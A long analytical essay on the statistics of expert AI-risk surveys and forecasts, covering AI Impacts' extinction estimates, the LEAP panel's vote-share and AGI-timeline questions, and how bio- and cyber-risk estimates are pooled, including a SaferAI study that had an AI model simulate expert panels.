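These answers are inconsistent, because loss of control is only one way for AI to cause extinction and so can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general, yet it got the higher figures. The same thing happened in the 2022 wave, when the median was 10% for loss of control (162 people) and 5% for extinction from AI in general (149 people). AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) suggested either noise or the representativeness heuristic, people's tendency to find a more specific story more believable. Noise looks less likely now,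 because the gap between the two means in 2023 was about 2.7 times its standard error.

The five-outcome question, by contrast, produced lower estimates. Extinction is surely an extremely bad outcome, but respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a mean of 9% and gave extinction or disempowerment 14% to 19% when asked directly. Dividing 100% among five outcomes probably leaves less for the worst one. The question also shows the same weakness of medians as the earlier example with outcomes A, B and C. In 2022, the medians for the five outcomes added up to only 60%, while the means added up to 99%, or 100% apart from rounding.

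Whether researchers became less worried between 2022 and 2023 depends on the question and the statistic. On the five-outcome question, the share of researchers who answered 10% or more fell from 48% to 38% and the mean fell from 14% to 9%, but the median stayed at 5%. On the two direct questions that AI Impacts asked in both years, the medians didn't change and the means changed by about one percentage point, in opposite directions.

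### Why the mean is three times the median

Half of the 1,321 people answered 5% or less. They add at most 2.5 points to the mean of 16.2%, so the other half adds at least 13.7. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, found in the raw data that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, so about one person in twenty said 70% or more.

The full range ran from 0% to 100%, so the geometric mean of odds fails here, as it did with the automation forecasts.

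### "At least 10%" and "more than 10%"

In the five-expert panel at the start, the shares answering "at least 10%" and "more than 10%" differed because one expert answered exactly 10%. A large survey probably has many such answers, because people tend to use round numbers. Lowering the cut-off from "at least 10%" to "at least 6%" would then change the share very little, while raising it to "at least 11%" could reduce it sharply.

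The published figures show signs of this rounding. The distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles was 19 points on the broadest question, 29 on the loss-of-control question and 19.9 on the 100-year question. Percentiles of 1% and 20%, 1% and 30%, and 0.1% and 20% would produce exactly these distances, and it is hard to find other round numbers that would. If that reading is right, it gives limits on the shares that Grace and colleagues did not report:

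| Researchers giving at least | Extinction or disempowerment, at any time | Extremely bad long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75% or more | about 64% or more |
| 5% | 50% or more | 58% |
| 10% | 47% | 38% |
| 25% | between 5% and 25% | about 10% |

The 64% is the share who gave some probability to both the best and the worst outcome. A writer can choose the 1% row to show that researchers are worried, or the 25% row to show that they aren't.

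The share giving more than 10% on the broadest question must lie between 25% and 47%, since at least a quarter of the answers were 20% or higher. Grace and colleagues label a chart "10% or higher" but describe the same numbers in their text as "greater than 10%", although the share above 10% could be much smaller. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) repeats the result as roughly 40% of respondents giving more than 10%.

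### Counting the researchers who never replied

People who ignore a survey are abstaining, much like experts who answer "don't know", and an analyst has the same options for handling them. Reporting 38% leaves them out, which assumes that they would have answered like everyone else.

The organisers had working email addresses for 18,459 people, and 2,704 of them answered the five-outcome question. About 1,030 of those, or 38%, gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 10%. The share among all 18,459 would be 6% if everyone who didn't answer would have given a lower probability, and 91% if they would all have given 10% or more. Neither extreme is believable, but the estimate depends heavily on what we assume about the people who didn't answer. For the share to be 20%, only about 17% of them could have given 10% or more, compared with 38% of those who answered.

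In 2023, 3,270 people opened the survey, 492 of them left without answering anything, and 95% of the remaining 2,778 finished. AI Impacts argues that dropping out can't have mattered much, because the median would still be 5% even if the least concerned 5% left early and another 5% skipped the extinction question. This calculation leaves out the 492. Counting all of them, and everyone who skipped the question, as 0% answers lowers the share at 10% or more from 38% to 31% and the share at 5% or more from 58% to 48%, which puts the median just below 5%. This is a harsh test, because the 492 could have seen only three pages of questions, and extinction first came up on the third.

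The 2022 result is less robust. Only 73% of the people who started that survey finished it, and 559 of the 738 respondents answered the five-outcome question. Counting the other 179 as below 10% would cut that year's share from 48% to 36%.

### The case against the sample

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey may have been biased towards alarm. An article about the 2022 wave, reposted on Upcarta as *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, criticises the response rate. The organisers contacted about 4,271 researchers, and 162 answered the loss-of-control question, which the critic calculated as a 4% response rate. Of those 162, 81 gave a probability of 10% or more. The critic also objected to the historian Yuval Noah Harari's claim in the *New York Times* that over 700 top academics had answered the question.

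The objection to Harari's number is fair, but the 4% response rate is misleading because most of the missing people never saw that question. AI Impacts shows each question to a random subset of respondents to keep the survey short. This makes the results less precise, but no more biased than if every respondent had seen the question. With 162 answers, the 50% figure has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The response rate that matters for bias is the one for the whole survey, which was 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023.

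To see who was missing, the organisers looked up public information on 369 people who responded in 2023 and 589 who did not. Grace and colleagues report that people in industry were 61% as common among responders as among non-responders, and women 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations and researchers in Asia also responded less often. Most of these gaps seem harmless. Academics and people in industry both gave a median estimate of 5% for extinction, and people who had studied in Asia gave a median of 10%, so including more people who had studied in Asia would have raised the figures.

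The effect of seniority is less clear. Grace and colleagues conclude that it made little difference, which is right for citations, since 59% of respondents with 1,000 or more gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. But the share was lower among those with more years in their current field, at 54% for five or more years, 51% for ten or more and 48% for twenty or more.

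None of this directly tests the critics' main suspicion, that worried people are more willing to reply. AI Impacts concedes that this is probably true of researchers who work on AI safety, but offers several reasons to think the effect is small. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". Only about 10% of respondents had given a great deal of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Respondents who had thought little or very little about those impacts still gave a median of 5% on extinction. The last reason is the best, because people who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to answer a survey out of concern about it.

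People who had thought about the subject a lot gave a median of 9%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found a similar pattern, with the experts least familiar with AI safety also the least concerned. Grace and colleagues raise the possibilities that studying the subject makes people worried and that worried people are more likely to study it. The table beside this discussion is unreliable. In it, 71% of the people who had thought a lot gave extremely bad outcomes a probability above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. But the next table gives the first group a median of 5%, which is impossible if 71% of them answered above 10%.

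### The case against the wording

Critics also doubt that people who write 5% mean it. In another study, college graduates gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower when they saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts replies that someone who means 0.0001% would write 0 or 1, not 5, and that nobody seems to have repeated the result. The reply is fairly convincing for the share at 10%, since it is hard to see how a tiny probability turns into 10% or 20%. It is weaker for the median, which a few people writing 5% to mean "unlikely" would be enough to shift.

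"Extinction" is also too narrow a label because the direct questions include permanent disempowerment. Nobody knows how much of the probability is for literal extinction, which AI Impacts counts among the survey's real weaknesses. Some respondents described other disasters in their comments. Headlines about AI wiping out humanity therefore overstate what the researchers said.

### What a share can tell a reader

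The share shows how common serious concern is. About 1,030 published researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, which refutes the claim that nobody who works on AI worries about extinction, whatever the researchers who didn't respond think. The share is weaker evidence for the "broad consensus" on catastrophic risk that *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites it to support, because 62% of respondents gave less than 10%.

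The share doesn't give the probability of the event, or even the panel's mean forecast. If 38% of people said at least 10%, the mean could be anywhere from 3.8% to about 44%. It would be 3.8% if those people all said exactly 10% and everyone else said 0%, and about 44% if they all said 100% and everyone else said just under 10%. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* warns that some readers make a similar mistake with the median, taking a median of 5% to mean that 5% of researchers expect disaster.

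Shares from other surveys depend just as much on the question. Grace and colleagues report that in a 2022 poll of computational linguists, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Each respondent decided what "plausible" meant, so the probability cut-off varied.

Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a more recent University College London survey in which researchers named the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, compared with 8.8% for misinformation and 7.1% for the impact on jobs. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 38% figure, because a researcher who puts extinction at 10% may still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. AI Impacts reports that the University College London survey had a response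 rate of 4%.

A self-selected audience can produce much higher numbers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports responses to an adapted version of the broadest question from people attending an event at Harvard University. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%. The audience wasn't a sample of AI researchers, and two years of AI progress separated the surveys, so the gap can't be attributed to selection alone.

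Kauk put the same question, word for word, to 241 language models in November 2026. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers'. Surveys, experts or forecasters came up in 18% of the models' explanations. The answers probably come partly from published figures, so a chatbot's estimate may not be independent of the survey.

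## Conditional answers and vote shares: the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

AI Impacts polls a largely new group of researchers in each wave, and nobody can score its distant forecasts for decades. The Forecasting Research Institute designed its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) to deal with both problems. Since June 2025, it has sent the same people five or six questions about once a month, usually with written rules for determining the correct answers. Two of the panel's most quotable results are easy to misread. The institute first published a forecast of how panellists would vote as if it were a probability. It later published a date for human-level AI that applies only if such AI arrives this century.

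### Who is on the panel

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) that 339 experts completed at least one of the first three surveys: 119 policy specialists, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public. Experts get $2,000 for a full year of surveys and can win prizes for accuracy.

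The institute weights experts to correct for who agreed to take part, not by performance. It uses raking, a method from opinion polling that adjusts the weights on one trait after another until the respondents match the invited group. For example, 14% of the invited experts had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good, but 28% of the respondents did. Weighting cut their share to 12%. Staff of the top AI companies made up 18% of the invited group and 8% of the respondents, and weighting raised their share to 16%. Each of the four professions counts for a quarter of the total weight.

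For the public, the institute matches the US population on age, gender, race or ethnicity, income, education and party. It leaves the superforecasters unweighted.

Murphy and colleagues found that weighting barely changed their main results. That is reassuring about the traits they used, but the weighting cannot correct for other differences. Most of the public panel had already completed long studies for the institute, and people willing to do that may think about AI differently from others of the same age, income and party.

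On most questions, each person gives a central estimate and 25th and 75th percentiles. The headline forecast is the median of the central estimates. The median expert expects generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024, while the median member of the public expects 10%.

The institute uses means instead when people divide 100% among several outcomes, because medians need not add up to 100%. It also averages two shares when answers fall exactly on a cut-off. For example, to report how many experts expect AI to score at least 90% on a set of hard maths problems, Murphy and colleagues averaged the share who answered 90% or more and the share who answered more than 90%.

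### Half doubt, half disagreement

A median of 18% does not show how unsure each expert is or how much the experts disagree. To measure both, Murphy and colleagues fitted a curve to each expert's three figures and averaged the curves, which amounts to taking the mean of the experts' probabilities for every possible outcome. They then split the variance of the pooled curve into the average of the experts' own variances and the variance of their mean forecasts.

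Suppose one expert expects 10% and another 30%, each with a standard deviation of 10 points. The experts' own uncertainty accounts for a variance of 100. Their forecasts lie 10 points either side of the 20% average, so their disagreement adds another 100, for a total of 200.

The real panel's result was almost the same. Across all the questions that let experts express uncertainty, each expert's own uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variation and disagreement between experts for 51%. A survey that collects only one central estimate per person therefore misses about half of the uncertainty. For work hours in 2030, the middle half of the experts' central estimates ran from 9% to 30%, while the middle half of the pooled distribution ran from 7.3% to 34.6%.

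The split is approximate because respondents gave the institute no forecasts beyond their low and high figures. The shape of the fitted curve determines the tails, and variance is very sensitive to them. Murphy and colleagues also acknowledge that averaging the curves is not necessarily the most accurate way to combine forecasts.

### The 23% chance of rapid progress

In the first survey, the institute described three possible scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the "moderate" scenario, it can do nearly all such jobs that take up to five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can. In the "rapid" scenario, it can compress years of research into months or less, write prize-worthy novels and outperform every freelance programmer.

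The institute asked what percentage of the panel would pick each scenario as the best match when surveyed in December 2030, not how likely each scenario was. The mean answers were 28% for slow and 23% for rapid (median 20%), which leaves 49% for moderate.

The November 2025 report nevertheless said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. Yarrow Bouchard objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025), comparing the figure to a predicted vote share. If a model predicts that a candidate will win 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning may be 80% or 90%, but is almost certainly not 55%.

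titotal, a pseudonymous writer on the same online forum, worked through the arithmetic in a longer critique. Take an expert who puts the chance of rapid progress at 23%. This expert thinks that 90% of the panel will vote "rapid" if progress is rapid, and that 20% will do so even if it isn't. The expected vote share is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or 36%. An expert who believes 23% should therefore answer 36%.

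The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The institute scores forecasts of this type by squared error, so the best answer is the mean of the possible outcomes, 36%. Under absolute error, the best answer would be the median, 20%, because the expert thinks that outcome has a 77% chance.

Running the same calculation backwards shows how little a vote share reveals about the probability behind it. Each row of this table is consistent with a forecast that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid":

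| Share voting "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share voting "rapid" if it is not | Implied chance of rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 60% | 10% | 26% |
| 90% | 5% | 21% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |

The vote share equals the probability if the panel will be unanimous and correct, as in the top row, or if the two kinds of mistaken vote happen to cancel out. In Bouchard's example of near-unanimity, forecasters predict what share of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a certain Icelandic volcano has erupted. Almost all will say yes or almost all will say no. Someone who puts the chance of an eruption at 51% would minimize expected squared error by answering 51%, but might well answer 100% if they took the question literally.

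### Three boxes for every possible future

Panellists also had to divide the votes among exactly three scenarios, so every other outcome had to go into one of them. Suppose an expert's beliefs about 2030 look like this:

- 15% that AI falls well short of the slow scenario
- 15% that it roughly matches the slow scenario
- 45% that it roughly matches the moderate scenario
- 20% that software reaches the rapid level but robots stay at the slow level
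- 5% that it matches the rapid scenario in full

Even if the institute had asked for probabilities, this expert would have had to give "slow" 30%, although half of that is for an outcome slower than the one described. The figure for "rapid" could be 5% or 25%, depending on whether the expert counts the mixed case as rapid. A reader who sees 25% next to a description of robots that can fix the plumbing in any home would badly misread this expert's view.

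Bouchard's main complaint was that the slow scenario already included a lot of progress, such as household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus did not expect reliable household robots until 2032. With no scenario for stagnation, panellists may have treated the slow one as the minimum and shifted all their answers upwards. This is plausible, but measuring the effect would require giving another group a different set of scenarios.

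One of the report's authors replied that "best match" was meant to cover outcomes beyond either end of the scale, and that some panellists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. The author agreed that the report should have included the words "best match" wherever it gave the results.

### The institute's reply

By early December 2025 the institute had changed the wording. In the revised report, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The institute also corrected *Introducing LEAP*, the post announcing the results, but copies of the original report are still online.

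The institute defended the question itself. Experts in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, so a plain question about the scenarios would have no agreed answer that the institute could use to score forecasts or pay prizes for accuracy. A vote of the panel provides one. Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago who helps lead the project, added that asking about other people's votes is useful when someone is stubborn. If Bob will say "rapid" whatever happens, his forecast of his colleagues' votes is more useful than his own opinion. Karger also argued that the error affected one question out of 18 and none of the report's main findings.

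titotal accepted the last point but not the one about Bob. A forecast that half the panel will vote "rapid" could come from someone who thinks rapid progress is 50% likely and trusts the panel to recognise it. It could also come from someone who thinks the panel will vote at random. titotal suggested asking people for their own probability, and then for the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice. The institute could score the second answer just as easily as a vote share, because the most common choice will either be "rapid" or not. This seems the better design, since it keeps everything that the institute wanted from the original question.

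The report's new wording cannot establish what the panellists had in mind when they answered. The scenario descriptions ran to more than three pages without repeating the question at the end, and one superforecaster admitted misreading it. The institute had already dropped another question about AI in schools because people had understood it in opposite ways.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) later used nearly the same scenarios but asked for each person's own probabilities. The average economist gave 61% to moderate or rapid progress combined, which leaves 39% for slow, compared with 28% in the first LEAP survey. The mean for rapid progress was 14% among the economists and 16% among the AI specialists. In February 2026 the LEAP panel answered a shorter version of this survey. Its median for rapid progress was 20%, with the middle half of the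 experts between 10% and 30%, the same median and range as on the original vote-share question.

If the shorter version also asked for people's own probabilities, the match suggests that many panellists were already giving their own probabilities in the earlier survey. In that case, the original "23% chance" was closer to what they meant than the corrected wording. But opinions may have changed in the eight months between the surveys, and the match could be a coincidence.

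The distinction matters more now that the institute uses progress scenarios as conditions for other forecasts, including risks in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) and benefits in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*. Calculating an overall figure requires multiplying each conditional forecast by the probability of its scenario and adding the results. Suppose a disaster has a 10% chance under rapid progress and a 1% chance otherwise. If rapid progress is 23% likely, the overall risk is about 3.1%. If it is 4% likely, as in the last row of the table, the overall risk is about 1.4%.

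### AGI by 2050, if it comes this century

The institute asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI) in a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the human labour.

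Panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. They then forecast the year, assuming that it happens. The median expert gave a probability of 80% and, on that assumption, a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The institute summarised this as most experts expecting AGI before 2100, with a median forecast of 2050. It is easy to conclude that the experts see an even chance of AGI by 2050, but the date leaves out the 20% probability that the panel will not agree on AGI this century. Multiplying by 80% puts it back:

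| Year | Chance by then, if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8). This is halfway between the 50% for 2050 and the 75% for 2065, so a straight line between those points gives 2057 or 2058.

The effect is small for early dates and grows for later ones. The overall chance reaches 25% in about 2042, only three years after the conditional date, but doesn't reach 90% this century. The effect also depends heavily on how likely the expert thinks AGI is this century, which the conditional dates leave out. With the same three conditional dates, an expert who was 95% sure of AGI this century would have an overall 50% date of about 2052, one who was 60% sure would have a date in the 2070s, and one who was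 40% sure would have none before 2100.

AI Impacts included answers of "never" in its curves, so its date of 2047 for machines that can do every task already accounts for people who think it will never happen. The comparable date from LEAP is therefore 2057 or 2058, not 2050. The two forecasts still differ in what they cover, because LEAP's definition excludes physical work, which should make its date earlier.

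### Multiply first, then pool

The 2057–2058 estimate is only approximate because it multiplies two medians, which may come from different people. Suppose three experts give these answers:

| Expert | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2057, if before 2100 | Overall chance by 2057 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 40% | 38% |
| B | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| C | 50% | 62.5% | 31% |

The medians of the second and third columns are 80% and 62.5%, which multiply to 50%. But the median of the experts' own overall chances is 38%.

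The mismatch arises because A is the most confident that AGI will come this century but expects it late. If the experts ranked in the same order in both columns, the same person would be the median in both, and multiplying the medians would give the right answer. People who doubt that AGI will come this century probably also tend to expect it later if it does come, so the true figure for the panel is probably not far from 2057, but confirming this would require the individual answers.

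The same tendency causes a different problem with means. Suppose one expert is 90% sure of AGI this century and, if it comes, 80% sure that it will come by 2050. Another is 10% sure of AGI this century and certain that it won't come by 2050. Their mean conditional chance for 2050 is 40%. But their mean overall chance is 36% for 2050 and 50% for the century, which implies a conditional chance of 36 / 50, or 72%. Counting both conditional answers equally gives a lot of influence to someone who was asked to imagine an event they consider unlikely. With either method, it is safer to work out each expert's overall chance first and then pool those.

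### When the panel decides what happened

The AGI question avoids the main fault of the vote-share question. Panellists forecast whether a vote will pass 50%, which either happens or doesn't, so an answer of 80% is a probability. But that is the probability that the panel will agree that AGI exists. If most panellists take three years to be convinced, a forecast of 2050 means that AGI arrives in 2047. The panel could also agree too early if a good demonstration impressed it.

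Using a majority also turns the future panel into a threshold rule, with the same weaknesses as the OECD's votes. A 51% vote counts the same as a 95% vote. If opinion stays close to an even split for several years and the institute repeats the survey, one round with unusual turnout could settle the question.

The result will also depend on who is on the panel. For the 2030 vote on the three scenarios, the institute promised a panel similar to its first one, which it described as 40% computer scientists, 35% policy specialists, 15% industry staff and 10% economists. The published forecasts gave each profession equal weight, so the mix of professions in the vote may differ from the mix in the forecasts it settles. The problem is greater for the AGI question because it stays open until 2100, while the institute has committed to running LEAP for at least three years.

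Panellists can win prizes for accuracy, and their own votes will help decide the outcomes they forecast. Someone who predicted few votes for "rapid" would therefore have a small financial reason to vote for something else. The institute plans to use a payment rule designed to make honest answers the most profitable, but it had not chosen one when the first report came out.

Outside measurements avoid most of these difficulties. In the same 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. The research organisation METR, which runs this test, measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

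But some questions that look purely factual can still be decided by a vote. In 2025 the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by the end of 2030. Under the institute's rules, if the people who solve one say that AI helped substantially, a panel of five mathematicians decides by majority vote whether it did.

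## Biological and cyber risk: combining experts' estimates step by step

Analysts of biological and cyber risk often break a disaster into steps, ask experts how likely each step is if the earlier ones succeed, and multiply the answers. These chains are often longer than the two judgments multiplied to get LEAP's overall chance of AGI. With several experts, analysts can either multiply each expert's answers and then pool the products, or pool the answers to each step and then multiply the pooled figures.

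Suppose two experts rate an attack that has two steps:

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Expert B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.09 or 0.25 |

If one expert gives an attack's two steps probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, both give the attack a 9% chance. Averaging their estimates for each step before multiplying gives 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, nearly three times either expert's estimate. Using the geometric mean of odds at each step gives the same result, because it also pools 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5.

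Averaging each step across experts before multiplying can also make the result too low. If expert A gives 0.9 to both of two steps and expert B gives 0.1 to both, their totals are 0.81 and 0.01, which average 0.41. Averaging the steps first gives 0.25. For two steps, the mean of the products equals the product of the means plus the covariance, which is positive when experts who rate one step high also tend to rate the other high. The relative gap can be larger in longer chains. With ten steps, an expert who gives 0.9 to each has a total of 0.35, and one who gives 0.5 to each has a total of 0.001. The mean of these totals is 0.17, but averaging each step first gives 0.7 to the tenth power, or 0.03.

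Multiplying first is the better default here too, because it keeps each expert's estimates for the steps together. It works less well for a panel of specialists who each understand one step. If A is the authority on step 1 and B on step 2, the right answer is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. If their specialties are reversed, it is 1%. Neither order of pooling gives those answers. To get them, the analyst would have to weight the experts differently at each step.

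### The 2025 epidemic forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, published in July 2025, avoids most of the step-by-step estimates by asking for the final probability directly. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records how likely a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people was in 2028. The panel then answered again under thirteen assumptions about what AI could do by early 2026, and under other assumptions about safeguards.

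| Assumption | Median expert's annual risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI gives half of non-experts an advanced laboratory skill | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on suppliers of genetic material | 0.4% |

The forecasters gave similar answers. The institute's summary reports medians but no means. A later survey by the institute shows how sensitive a mean would be to extreme answers. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people about a slightly broader event, a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median was again 0.3%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

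Those quartiles put the mean at about 0.33% or higher, because a quarter of the panel said 1% or more and another quarter said between 0.3% and 1%. The quartiles set no useful upper limit on the mean. One person answering 25% would add about 0.3 percentage points to it and hardly affect the median.

Most of the July panel expected AI to match the virologists between 2030 and 2040. Working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the institute found that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. Judging by the panel's own answers, this timing error also made its risk estimate much too low. The 0.3% baseline must already include some chance that AI reaches the capability. An expert who held both median views (0.3% overall and 1.5% with the capability) can have given the capability at most a 20% chance of arriving in time, because 20% × 1.5% = 0.3%. On learning about o3, that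 expert should have raised their risk estimate fivefold, to 1.5%.

The later panel answered after the institute had published the o3 result, but its median was still 0.3%. This is only weak evidence that experts don't update as their conditional answers imply, because some members may not have known about the result and most or all of them were not on the earlier panel.

There were also good reasons for a smaller update. In a randomised trial with 153 novices, 5.2% of those with AI completed three core laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet, a difference that could be due to chance. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which reports the trial, found that people with AI were probably more likely to complete the intermediate steps, though. Mid-2025 models that did well on a written test were therefore not much help in the laboratory,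 and the 1.5% estimate may have been too high from the start.

### From puzzles to the probability of a cyberattack

The research organisation SaferAI has tried to link test scores to harm explicitly. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) starts with one step of a cyberattack, in which a criminal group creates and deploys malware. Professional forecasters had put the group's chance of success without AI at 25%. The analysts picked five hacking puzzles from the Cybench benchmark, and the fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours to solve them. For each puzzle, cybersecurity experts estimated the group's chance of success if that puzzle were the hardest its AI model could solve.

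The experts met online for two hours in two separate groups. For each puzzle, they had seven and a half minutes to read the material and answer, five minutes to discuss and two and a half minutes to revise. Seven people answered every question, but the analysts excluded two of these people for misreading the question. The mean of the remaining answers was a 30–35% chance of success with the AI models of the time and a 40–65% chance with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles.

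The individual answers to the fourth puzzle show what the discussion did:

| Expert | Group | First answer | Revised answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 55% | 60% |
| 3 | A | 40% | 55% |
| 4 | A | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | B | 35% | 33% |
| 7 | B | 32% | 33% |
| **Mean** | | 44% | 48% |
| **Median** | | 40% | 55% |

Estimates within each group moved closer together, but the gap between the two groups' averages grew from 18 to 25 points. Group A thought many criminal groups have limited skills and would gain a lot from a model this good. Group B thought competition puzzles are neat, isolated problems, while real malware development is messy. Neither group heard the other's argument before revising.

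One person in group A changed their mind, which raised the median by 15 points and the mean by four. The median is also high only because group A had three members and group B had two. One more answer of 33% would have lowered the median to 44% and the mean from 48% to 46%.

### Nine models of cyber losses

SaferAI then modelled the whole chain, from attackers to damage, for nine kinds of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success. The chance of success is found by multiplying the probabilities of several steps.

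Human experts worked on only one of the nine models, which covers ransomware attacks on smaller companies. The analysts approached 43 specialists and nine agreed. Each had to make 50 estimates, covering ten factors at five levels of AI ability. For each estimate, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop led by superforecasters and answered again.

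To pool the ranges, the analysts fitted a curve to each one and ran a simulation. The computer picks one expert at random, with equal chances for each, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves, multiplies the values, and repeats the process many times. Because the simulation multiplies before it pools, it would give 0.09 in the two-expert example. The result is a linear opinion pool of the experts' views about total damage. The simulation still misses some connections between factors. For example, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* notes that the models do not link the number of attackers to the chance of success, although easier attacks would probably attract more people.

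The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, which can't go above 100%. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the assumed AI became more capable. One expert gave an estimate that was a third of the no-AI baseline, and another gave the same estimate for all five levels of AI ability.

### AI models in place of experts

For the other eight models, the analysts used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in place of a panel and had it answer as five different cybersecurity specialists. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values. A second round of answers didn't improve the estimates, so the analysts used only one round.

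On the ransomware model, where a comparison was possible, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The human panel's estimate of how much AI increases total losses was much larger than the simulated panel's, in places by more than a factor of ten. Multiplying estimates along a chain can easily produce a gap this large, because biases in the same direction compound. If the simulated experts put the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage each at half the human figure, their total losses would be an eighth of the human total.

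In two of the nine models, AI at the level it had reached by October 2025 reduced expected losses. The simulated experts argued that current tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But part of the drop comes from how the analysts handled ranges. For quantities, they used a curve whose mean is (lower limit + 4 × best guess + upper limit) / 6. Suppose the baseline has a best guess of 10 and limits of 1 and 100, which gives a mean of 23.5. A simulated expert who thinks AI helps a little raises the best guess to 11 but gives a narrower range of 5 to 20. The mean falls to 11.5, about half the baseline, although the expert thought the number had gone up. Murray and colleagues report that the simulated experts often replaced wide, lopsided ranges with narrow, symmetric ones.

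### The same limit, two verdicts

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but they want future versions to help companies and regulators set limits on expected harm. Whether an AI model meets such a limit would then depend on the pooling rule. Suppose nine experts estimate the extra annual damage, in billions of dollars, at 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 3 and 12, and the limit is $1 billion. The model passes if the estimates are pooled by their median, $0.5 billion, but fails if they are pooled by their mean, $2 billion.

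Something similar happened with the ransomware panel. The mean of its simulated results was above the 75th percentile, so a company whose limit fell between those two values would release the model if it used the median but not if it used the mean.

If the limit is on *expected* damage, the mean is the right figure, because an expected value is a mean. Unlike medians, means also add up across the nine kinds of attack. But with means, one or two very worried experts can decide the outcome. A regulator could instead set a rule about confidence, but it would have to choose who has the burden of proof. In the example, two of the nine experts' estimates are above the limit. The model could be released if the regulator needed 90% confidence that the damage would exceed $1 billion before stopping it, but not if the company had to show 90% confidence that it wouldn't.

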